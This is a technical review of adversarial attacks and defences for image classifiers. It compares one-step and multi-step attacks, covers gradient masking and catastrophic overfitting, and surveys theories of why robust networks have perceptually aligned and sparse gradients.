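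A loss with a single input shows how a full step can overshoot. Let $\delta$ run from $-1$ to $1$, with 1 as the full budget, and let $L(\delta) = 0.5 + 0.4\sin(4\delta)$. The slope at zero is 1.6, so the linear prediction for a full step is a loss of 2.1. But the curve peaks at about $\delta = 0.39$ and then falls, so FGSM's full step gives a loss of 0.20, lower than the starting loss of 0.5. PGD with quarter-budget steps reaches 0.84, then 0.86, and then alternates between those two points because the slope has opposite signs there. With two classes, a loss above $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ means a wrong answer, so PGD succeeds on its first step and FGSM fails. For this loss, $\gamma$ is 1.9.

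FGSM can succeed even when $\gamma$ is large, because the cross-entropy is curved even when the logits are linear. Suppose the logits of a two-class model are exactly linear, and a full step takes the margin from 3 to $-5$. The loss rises from 0.05 to 5.01, but extrapolating from its initial slope gives a rise of only 0.38. So $\gamma$ is at least 4.6, yet FGSM is still the best possible attack, since the loss rises as the margin falls. Checking whether the logits are linear requires measuring the error on the logits or the margin.

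This curvature is useful for training. Qin and colleagues prove that under the cross-entropy the linear term is at most $\sqrt{2(\gamma + |e|)/p_y}$, where $p_y$ is the model's probability for the correct class and $e$ is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. When $e$ is small and $p_y$ is reasonably high, a small $\gamma$ therefore forces the linear term to be small too.

### How training on one-step attacks bends the loss

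Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, were the first to try adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a network called Inception v3 on a mixture of clean images and images altered by a one-step attack towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, the trained network's accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for an undefended network. The training gave almost no protection against a multi-step version of the same attack, which recomputes the gradient at each step. Accuracy under that attack was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the undefended network.

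Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Adversarial training is meant to lower the worst loss within the budget, but training on FGSM images lowers only the loss at the point where FGSM lands. That loss can become small because the network becomes robust, so that no allowed change produces a high loss, or because the loss surface bends so that the gradient leads FGSM to a harmless point while inputs with a high loss remain elsewhere in the budget. The second outcome is possible because the attack's direction depends on the weights that training adjusts, and both outcomes satisfy the training objective equally well.

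Tramèr and colleagues found the bent surface in Kurakin's network by comparing one-step and multi-step attacks on the same 1,000 images. The loss after one step was 19% of the multi-step loss for an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% for the one trained on one-step attacks. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The gradient in the adversarially trained network pointed in an unhelpful direction, but it had not vanished. Its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network.

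Two further attacks confirmed this. The first used perturbations computed on a different, undefended network and caused an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for a one-step attack computed on the trained network itself. An attacker who did not know the weights therefore did better than one who did. The second attack moved every pixel by half the budget in a random direction, then used the other half for a gradient step computed from the new position, which raised the error rate to 64.8%. In this case of gradient masking, the misleading bends were evidently confined to a small region around each image, and a random move was enough to leave it.

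The results for the ordinary network also weaken the linearity hypothesis. The one-step attack made the network misclassify 69.6% of the images, but it reached only 19% of the multi-step attack's loss and moved in a very different direction, as the low cosine similarity shows. The gap in loss is partly due to cross-entropy having no upper limit, which lets a multi-step attack keep raising the loss long after the prediction has changed. The difference in direction is harder to explain this way, so many of the one-step successes may be due to a nearby decision boundary rather than linearity.

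### Catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that one-step attacks could work for training if FGSM started from a random point inside the budget. For several years, researchers had taken the earlier results to mean that such attacks were useless for this purpose. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, FGSM training from the original image gave 0.00% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. A random start raised accuracy to 44.01%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. Training on seven-step PGD gave 50.69% but took 69 minutes instead of 12.

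The method was fragile, and accuracy fell back to 0.00% when Wong and colleagues lengthened the step to 16/255. Tramèr and colleagues had also trained a network on attacks with a random start, though they used handwritten digits and a more restricted start. Their network kept over 90% accuracy under that attack but only 18.0% under PGD. Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting, in which a network gains some real robustness early in training, then loses all of it within one epoch (one pass through the training data).

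Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked what changes in that epoch. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point within the perturbation budget around it. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there. In an 18-layer network trained with FGSM at 8/255, the collapse came around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss never exceeded 1.05 times the average FGSM loss.

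Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. On a clean image, most of its ReLU units were off, but slight random noise switched on nearly half of them, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The researchers could not find a comparable filter in deep networks, so the mechanism there may be more spread out.

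Researchers disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it gives training a greater variety of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations with every pixel forced to the edge of the budget, which removes the variety that a random start adds. The resulting network was about as robust (50.64%) as one from ordinary PGD training (50.48%). They argued that a random start helps only because it shortens the average perturbation, which makes a linear prediction more accurate. A random start followed by a step of 10/255 gives perturbations of the same average length as a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM training with that smaller step, stopped before any collapse, reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start.

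*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a different explanation, that the random start helps a network recover after a collapse. In its experiments, FGSM training without a random start stayed robust if it switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. Both explanations could be right, since a shorter step may delay the collapse and a random start may sometimes reverse it. Either way, the random start doesn't fully solve the problem. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 only from 6/255 to 9/255.

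More steps during training usually prevent the problem. Qin and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and attacked each version with their strongest multi-step attack, again at 8/255:

| PGD steps in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Typical size of $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.42% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 2 | 83.67% | 0.0% | about 10 |
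| 4 | 87.70% | 45.91% | about 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.20% | 46.03% | about 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.78% | 46.14% | about 0.1 |

Accuracy on clean images does not reveal the difference. Between two and four steps, $\gamma$ falls by a factor of about 100 and the network becomes robust, while further steps add almost nothing. This threshold does not always hold, though. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a robust network with two steps at the same budget, using steps half the size of the budget and a different training schedule. With larger budgets, their two-step training also collapsed.

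Both groups also trained networks directly for linearity. Qin and colleagues added a penalty on $\gamma$, and their network kept 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack, even though each training update used only two gradient steps to estimate $\gamma$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion penalised low gradient alignment, which prevented catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training at budgets up to 32/255 on CIFAR-10. Removing the curvature prevents the collapse, which is good evidence that the curvature causes it.

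### Four outcomes of the comparison

When researchers run a full-budget one-step attack and a multi-step attack on the same model, there are four possible outcomes. Each has a usual interpretation, but other causes can produce the same outcome.

| One step | Many steps | Usual reading | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model is fragile and nearly linear | The loss is curved, but the boundary is close |
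| Fails | Fails | The model may be robust | Masked gradients mislead both attacks |
| Fails | Succeeds | The gradient at the input is masked | The one step used only part of the budget |
| Succeeds | Fails | The multi-step attack is stuck | The multi-step attack has poor settings |

Defenders hope that **both attacks fail**, but historically this outcome has been the most deceptive. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of masking that the defence's own design causes. Some defences had steps without a usable derivative, some added randomness, and some ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

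For steps without a usable derivative, "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" ran the defence normally to compute the output, but replaced the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value before classification. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient attacks stall immediately. But rounding changes the image very little, so the attacker can get a useful direction by computing the gradient as if rounding changed nothing. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences in the paper that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

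Even without deliberate obfuscation, measured accuracy can depend on which quantity the attack is designed to raise. Qin and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network by raising the largest wrong logit relative to the correct one, and measured 55.26% accuracy. When they ran a separate attack towards each class, accuracy fell to 49.79%.

A network after catastrophic overfitting is the clearest example of a multi-step attack succeeding where a one-step attack fails. The gradient at the original image is misleading, but the gradients a short distance away are good enough for PGD to succeed.

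Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, the first of which is that a one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack. A multi-step attack should be at least as strong as a single step, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck at a point where no small move raises the loss. Tramèr and colleagues found a case of this in the network trained on one-step attacks, where their single gradient step after a random move caused an error rate of 64.8% and two gradient steps from the original image caused 58.3%. The other warning signs are that attacks without access to the weights beat attacks with access, that an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy to zero, that random search finds adversarial examples where gradients do not, and that a larger budget does not make attacks more successful.

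These checks are meant to catch defences that mislead multi-step attacks. A network that has gone through catastrophic overfitting passes the first check easily, because PGD does far better on it than FGSM. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports accuracies of 76.31% under one PGD step and 43.65% under 20, and counts this as a sign that the defence doesn't obfuscate its gradients. The drop is a reason to trust the 20-step attack, but not the gradient at the original image. If the single step used only part of the budget, as PGD steps normally do, the gap is also weak evidence about curvature. The same paper's random search tried 100 points per image, whereas Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more.

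One-step attacks can also distort the comparison in the opposite direction, by making images easier to classify. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images and found that it classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on the budget. This effect, which they called label leaking, occurs because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient and changes the image so regularly that a network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label. The effect disappeared when they used one-step attacks that didn't need the correct label, or multi-step attacks, whose changes are less predictable. They therefore advised against using FGSM with the correct label to evaluate robustness.

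Curvature may also be part of the explanation. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported label leaking even when the attack didn't use the true label. For budgets of roughly one to three brightness levels, a step in the gradient's direction lowered the trained networks' loss, just as the full step does in the sine example. A network can then do better on attacked images without decoding anything from the perturbation.

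### What agreement between the attacks shows

The argument from one-step attacks to learned features depends on a robust network's loss rising about as much after one full step as after many small ones, and the evidence for this is fairly good. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the average FGSM and PGD losses stayed close throughout training in a network trained on PGD. In a network trained on FGSM, they started close but separated once masking set in. For Qin's networks trained with four or more steps, a $\gamma$ of about 0.1 implies that FGSM gets within about 0.2 of the highest loss in the budget.

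When the two attacks reach similar losses, and stronger attacks find no higher loss, the gradient at the image gives a nearly optimal direction for the whole budget. If the margin also rises by the predicted amount, the gradient gives the size of the effect too, and in this sense describes the function near the input. These results are averages over many images, so the gradient could still be misleading for a particular image. Also, $\gamma$ is found by a search, in Qin's case with 50 gradient steps, which may miss the point where the linear prediction is worst.

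The gradient can be a better guide in robust networks, where one-step attacks usually fail to change the answer, than in ordinary ones, where they usually succeed. One-step success is therefore weak evidence of local linearity. A close match between one-step and multi-step losses is much stronger evidence, whether or not either attack succeeds.

Local linearity is not evidence that a network has learned features, because untrained networks can have it too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a gradient alignment of 0.85 in their 18-layer network before any training. They also proved that alignment is at least 0.5 in a very wide one-layer convolutional network with random weights. Curvature penalties don't select particular patterns in the data either, since they only discourage the gradient from changing near each input.

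### Robustness evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2020, when researchers commonly checked defences by comparing FGSM with PGD. They still use this comparison to detect masking, but they measure robustness with stronger attacks. The standard choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that need little tuning. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it the most reliable evaluation to date. AutoAttack includes versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the cross-entropy, and another uses differences between logits, which still give a useful gradient when the model is very confident. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, a random search that can succeed where gradients are masked because it doesn't use them.

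RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and flags models for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024), trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of images correctly when they are clean and 73.71% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first, so the leaderboard's best verified accuracy under attack had not improved since 2024.

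The second entry shows why the leaderboard lists both numbers. MeanSparse adds an operation to the same network, which raises accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. Athalye's method replaces a step that gives poor gradients with a smooth approximation. But an attack using this method lowered accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network, so some of the apparent gain came from gradient masking.

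Researchers have started to automate such checks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, screens models for masking before the main attacks, partly by comparing attacks that use the weights with attacks that don't. Catastrophic overfitting also remains a problem at large budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement* reports that at a budget of 32/255 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, a noise-based variant of FGSM training retained 0.00% accuracy, while ten-step PGD training retained 4.13%.

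Some of the errors that the best networks still make are not failures of robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that their network misclassified, and people got many of them wrong too. Those images no longer count as adversarial examples, because the attack changed what people see in them even though it stayed within the usual limit on perturbation size.

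## Why the gradients of robust models look meaningful to people

The gradient of a robust network predicts the loss fairly well across the perturbation budget. People can also usually recognise the outlines of objects in it, which predicting the loss well doesn't guarantee. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. They also use the term for what happens when an attack follows a robust network's gradient far beyond the usual budget and the image gradually turns into something that people recognise as the target class.

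One explanation of these effects is that robustness keeps gradients close to the directions in which real images vary. Another is that the norm used to measure the attacks in training can bias training towards tidy gradients, whatever the data look like.

### Outlines in the gradient

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues displayed the loss gradients of networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. To display the gradients for colour images, they only clipped extreme values and rescaled the rest.

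One proposed explanation for why the gradients of robust models look meaningful is that adversarial training makes a network ignore small pixel changes, which people also ignore, so the network should respond to images more as people do. This can't be the whole explanation, because a network could ignore every small change and still depend on some large pattern that means nothing to a person.

Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with a much larger perturbation limit than in training. On robust networks, the attack often produced images that looked like members of another class, whether the training attacks had an $\ell_2$ or an $\ell_\infty$ limit. On ordinary networks, it produced noisy copies of the original images.

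### Generating images with a classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned this effect into a way of making pictures. To generate an image of class $y$, they solve

$$x = \underset{\|x' - x_0\|_2 \le \epsilon}{\arg\min} \; L(x', y),$$

where $x_0$ is a random starting image. For ImageNet, they shrank the training images of the class by a factor of four, fitted a Gaussian distribution to them, drew a sample and enlarged it, which gives a blurry arrangement of colours typical of the class. From there they ran targeted PGD towards $y$ for 60 steps of size 1, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 40.

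This procedure differs from an ordinary targeted attack only in its starting image and its budget. The ImageNet network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 3, and this procedure uses a budget of 40. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, a change of length 3 alters each value by about 2 brightness levels out of 255, and a change of length 40 alters each by about 26. A robust network keeps its answer under most changes too faint to see, so the attack has to make a larger change, which people can see.

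When Tsipras and colleagues used the same large perturbation budget for ordinary and robust networks, only the robust ones produced recognisable objects. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain why it resembles an object, and the gradients must also point in different directions. Earlier researchers got recognisable pictures from ordinary networks only by adding terms to the optimisation that favour natural-looking images.

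Santurkar and colleagues measured the quality of their robust classifier's images with two standard scores. The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently. On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images scored 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 331.9 for real images. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares generated images with real ones, and lower values are better. The robust classifier's images scored 36.0 on this measure, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4.

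The researchers explain the scores by describing their images as essentially adversarial examples. Attacks on one network often fool others, so these images can make the scoring classifier confident without being realistic. On CIFAR-10, even their Inception Score was lower than BigGAN's (7.5 against 9.22). So a robust gradient does add visible features of the class, but a high score from another network is poor evidence of how realistic the images are.

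The same classifier could also fill in missing parts of a photograph by lowering the loss for the correct class while penalising changes to the intact part. When the result differed from the original, it often still looked plausible enough that a person judging by eye would not have known it was wrong.

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) later used a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, which makes images by gradually removing noise, and reported better images than with an ordinary classifier's gradients.

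### Recognisable gradients without adversarial training

These robust networks had all been trained on attacks, so the effect might have come from the training method rather than from robustness. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested this with randomised smoothing in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*. Smoothing replaces a classifier's scores for an image with their average over many copies of the image, each with different Gaussian noise added. If one class leads by enough in this average, a theorem guarantees that no $\ell_2$ perturbation below a certain size can change the predicted class.

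Kaur and colleagues smoothed a 50-layer ImageNet network that had been trained on noisy images but not on attacks. They then ran PGD towards a target class with a budget of 40. At each step, they averaged the target logit's gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image, because the average over all possible noise can't be computed exactly. The resulting images resembled the target class, while PGD on an ordinary network with the same budget again produced grainy versions of the original.

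When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack scattered features of the target class across the image, whereas at 1.0 it tended to produce a single coherent object. Some images generated from random starting points lacked overall coherence. For example, one solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

The smoothed classifier's output is an average, so its true gradient is also an average. Averaging 20 gradients therefore estimates that gradient and isn't a way of cleaning up the picture afterward. Still, averaging might remove visual noise from any picture, which suggests that smoothness may matter more than resistance to attacks as such.

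A network can have readable gradients without high robust accuracy. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found recognisable features in networks trained against attacks with a small budget. These networks were not highly robust, but their accuracy on clean images was close to that of ordinary networks.

Helland and VanHoudnos suggest what the different training methods have in common. They replace the loss inside adversarial training with its first-order approximation. By the dual-norm identity, the worst attack then adds $\epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_q$ to the ordinary loss, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. Training therefore approximately minimises

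$$L(\theta, x, y) + \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_q .$$

The loss term places the decision boundary between the classes, and the gradient term keeps the surface smooth. Smoothness alone would not make perturbations recognisable, since a network that gives every image the same scores is perfectly smooth and has a gradient of zero. Helland and VanHoudnos argue that the two terms together are sufficient. Their evidence is visual. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey, points out that claims about robust vision models matching human perception also rest mostly on visualisations.

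### Why gradients might follow the image manifold

A penalty on the gradient's length treats all directions alike, so it doesn't explain why the remaining gradient looks like part of an image. According to *MAGIC* (2022), a paper on image synthesis, Kim and colleagues conjectured that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the image manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju developed a similar idea into a theory and tested it in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023).

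Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Real images occupy a small part of the space of all possible inputs, and many researchers model this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Close to any image, the surface is almost flat. The directions along it form the tangent space and correspond to realistic changes to the image, such as a slight turn of the head. A change perpendicular to the tangent space leads off the manifold, as does most random pixel noise.

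The gradient of a score $f$ at $x$ splits into a part along the manifold, $\nabla^{\text{on}} f$, and a perpendicular part, $\nabla^{\text{off}} f$. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the perpendicular part is small exactly when the network is robust to off-manifold noise. Let $u$ be Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and $u_{\text{off}}$ its perpendicular part. Then

$$\lim_{\sigma \to 0} \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x + u) - f(x)\big)^2} = \frac{\|\nabla^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} .$$

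The proof uses the first-order approximation, in which small noise $u$ changes the score by $u^\top \nabla f$. The average squared change is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2$, or $\sigma^2 \|\nabla^{\text{off}} f\|^2$ if only the part of the noise perpendicular to the manifold is added. Under this approximation, the ratio of the second average to the first equals the fraction of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold, so a ratio of 0.1 means 10% lies off it. The theorem doesn't show that this fraction is small for robust networks.

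### The link to the best possible classifier

Srinivas and colleagues argue that a good classifier ought to have gradients that follow the manifold. Their ideal is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the true distribution of images in each class and computes the exact probability of each label. If all classes are equally common, its gradient is

$$\nabla \log p(y = i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y = i) - \sum_j p(y = j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid y = j) .$$

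Each term $\nabla \log p(x \mid y = j)$ is a score in the statistical sense, not a logit. It points in the direction that most quickly makes $x$ more typical of class $j$. The proof assumes that these directions lie along the manifold, so any weighted sum of them does too.

The formula also removes whatever doesn't help tell the classes apart. Suppose the backgrounds in a collection of cat and dog photographs are unrelated to the animal. The background part of the score is then the same vector $b$ for both classes. Since the probabilities add up to one, the background part of the gradient is $b - \sum_j p(y = j \mid x)\, b = 0$. Only the part of the image that carries information about the label remains. Srinivas and colleagues call the corresponding surface the signal manifold, and the irrelevant part the distractor.

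But some backgrounds are informative. Santurkar and colleagues trained an $\ell_\infty$-robust classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, then tried to use it to turn zebras into horses. This failed because the classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky. If blue sky is more common in the horse photographs, it is part of the signal, and even a Bayes-optimal gradient would include it. People could recognise the sky without realising that the classifier used it as evidence for "horse".

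The theory also implies that two different networks would have similar gradients if both approached the Bayes-optimal classifier, whatever calculations they used internally. This is because the gradient of that classifier depends only on the data. As a network's gradient gets closer to the Bayes-optimal one, it shows more about how the classes differ and less about the particular network.

Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that real robust networks resemble this ideal, and they offer an argument based on the training objective. A gradient penalty acts on both the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient, but the training images all lie on the manifold. Making the network less sensitive along the manifold makes these images harder to separate, which increases the classification loss, while making it less sensitive to off-manifold changes does not. The penalty should therefore remove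 the off-manifold part first.

### Three regimes of robustness

To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of robustness, using gradient penalties, randomised smoothing or PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, provided an estimate of the manifold with 128 dimensions out of 3,072. They then perturbed images along and off this manifold by the same distance. They found the same three regimes with each method:

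- **Weak robustness.** Networks with little or no robustness training were accurate, but off-manifold changes affected their outputs more than changes along the manifold. Their gradients looked like noise.
- **Bayes-aligned robustness.** With more training for robustness, sensitivity to off-manifold changes fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. These networks were still accurate, and their gradients were the most recognisable.
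- **Excessive robustness.** With stronger training still, sensitivity along the manifold also fell. Accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less recognisable.

The last regime is evidence that more robustness doesn't always make gradients more readable. It also fits the argument about the training objective, which implies that insensitivity along the manifold reduces accuracy.

To measure recognisability without human judges, Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model to estimate the score of the data, then compared it with the network's gradient using LPIPS, a similarity measure based on another network's activations that matches human judgements fairly well. The similarity peaked in the middle regime. The score describes everything that makes an image more probable, including its background, so this similarity supports the claim that gradients follow the manifold, but not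 the stronger claim that they pick out the signal.

Researchers tested the stronger claim, the signal hypothesis, on handwritten digits by placing the letter "A" above or below each digit. The letter was the same in every image, so it carried no information about the label. Even an ordinary network reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. This supports the hypothesis in a case where the researchers knew exactly which part of the image mattered.

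The CIFAR-10 measurements are weaker evidence that gradients are confined to the manifold than they seem. There are 2,944 dimensions off the manifold and 128 along it, so a random off-manifold change of a given size is spread over many more directions. A network reacts equally to small random changes of both kinds when only 4% of its gradient's squared length lies along the manifold. If it reacts twice as strongly to changes along the manifold, the share is still only about 15%. For the share to reach half, it would have to react 4.8 times as strongly. A network can therefore be more robust off the manifold than along it, per unit of distance, while most of its gradient points off the manifold.

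Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. The correlation between the two across several training methods is good evidence that they are connected. It is less clear how much of the gradient's appearance the manifold explains.

### Why $\ell_\infty$ training favours sparse gradients

Many gradients of robust models also have just a few strong lines on an almost blank background. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the norm of the training attacks.

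A two-pixel example shows why the norm matters. Suppose that going from one class to the other changes the first pixel by 1 and the second by 0.5, and that a linear score must rise by 1 between them. Of the many weight vectors that satisfy this condition, the one with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is $(1, 0)$, which gives the second pixel no weight even though it is informative. The one with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm is $(0.8, 0.4)$, which is proportional to the actual difference between the classes. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks penalises the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, so it should favour gradients with a few large entries.

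Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. They study a training objective with three terms: the ordinary loss, a penalty for how far an attack of size $\epsilon$ can push the score in the wrong direction, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. This objective is the same as adversarial training for certain simple losses, but only similar to it for the usual cross-entropy.

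The theorem describes what happens as the number of training images $n$ and the width $m$ grow without limit, while the budget $\epsilon$ and the weight-decay strength $\lambda$ shrink to zero. The ratio $\lambda/\epsilon$ must approach a positive constant $\alpha$, and $\epsilon$ must shrink slowly enough that both $\log^{3/2}(n)/(\epsilon\sqrt{n})$ and $1/(\epsilon\sqrt{m})$ go to zero. Some sequence of the trained networks then converges to a function that has the lowest possible loss on the whole data distribution and, among all such functions, minimises

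$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, \mu(x) \, dx + \alpha \, [f]_{\mathcal{B}} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the density of the data. The first term is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. The second, the Barron semi-norm, measures how large the weights of a very wide two-layer network must be to represent $f$. When several classifiers are equally accurate, training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks therefore selects one that balances a small $\ell_1$ gradient norm against low complexity.

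The theorem also assumes that the loss doesn't change too abruptly with the score, that constant classifiers are strictly worse than the best one, and that some function with a finite Barron semi-norm achieves the lowest loss. It applies to networks that minimise the objective almost exactly, which ordinary training may not do. With one permitted choice, $m = n$ and $\epsilon = \lambda = n^{-1/3}$, the first quantity that must go to zero is still about 6 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so the theorem guarantees little for a dataset of this size.

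The density of the data must also be positive everywhere in the region of possible inputs. Srinivas and colleagues assume instead that images lie on a thin surface with nothing around it. Both explanations could still approximately describe real networks, but their theorems can't simply be combined.

### Sparsity in trained networks

Lunk and colleagues checked the prediction on deeper networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with several $\ell_\infty$ budgets and five random seeds per budget, and they examined existing 50-layer networks for ImageNet. On both datasets, networks trained with larger budgets had gradients with a smaller average $\ell_1$ norm and a larger share of entries close to zero. The effect appeared even at small budgets that hardly reduced accuracy on clean images. Few entries were exactly zero, so the gradients are only approximately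 sparse.

Counting the entries below a fixed threshold can mislead, because dividing a gradient by ten moves many entries below the threshold without changing the picture. Lunk and colleagues therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on scale:

$$H(g) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|g\|_1 / \|g\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1} .$$

It equals 0 when all $d$ entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one entry is nonzero. It also rose with the training budget on both datasets.

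For two-layer networks trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, the researchers report a gradient Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem. A gradient of 3,072 independent Gaussian values would score about 0.21 and look like static. At least in these small networks, then, the degree of sparsity can't be what makes a gradient recognisable. The large entries also have to be in the right places, and the sparsity theorem doesn't determine where they will be.

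A gradient can also look tidy when it is for a class that isn't in the picture. For a photograph of a hummingbird, Lunk and colleagues computed the gradients of the logits for "goldfish" and "tennis ball". In adversarially trained networks, these gradients were also sparser and more structured than the noisy gradients of an ordinary network. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that some of the visible structure doesn't depend on the class.

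### Changing the norm of the training attacks

If sparsity comes from the attack norm, changing the norm should change the gradient. The example with two pixels gives a different answer for each norm:

| Attack norm in training | Penalised norm of the gradient | Preferred weights in the example | Result in trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | (1, 0) | Hoyer sparsity rises with the budget |
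| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | (0.8, 0.4) | Hoyer sparsity stays about the same or falls |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | (0.67, 0.67) | Not tested by Lunk and colleagues |

Lunk and colleagues ran the $\ell_2$ test with 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks made the networks more robust and changed the $\ell_1$ norm of their gradients, but it didn't increase Hoyer sparsity, which fell slightly at larger budgets. Stronger weight decay also had little effect on Hoyer sparsity.

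They also constructed a problem with two inputs in which the label is random in a central square, so many decision boundaries are equally accurate there. With $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the boundary in the square ran partly parallel to the axes, so the gradient there depended on only one input at a time. With $\ell_2$ attacks, it ran roughly diagonally. Both results match the theory, so at least part of the tidy look of $\ell_\infty$-trained networks comes from the training penalty. A blank area in such a gradient may contain pixels that are informative about the class but that the penalty discouraged the network from using.

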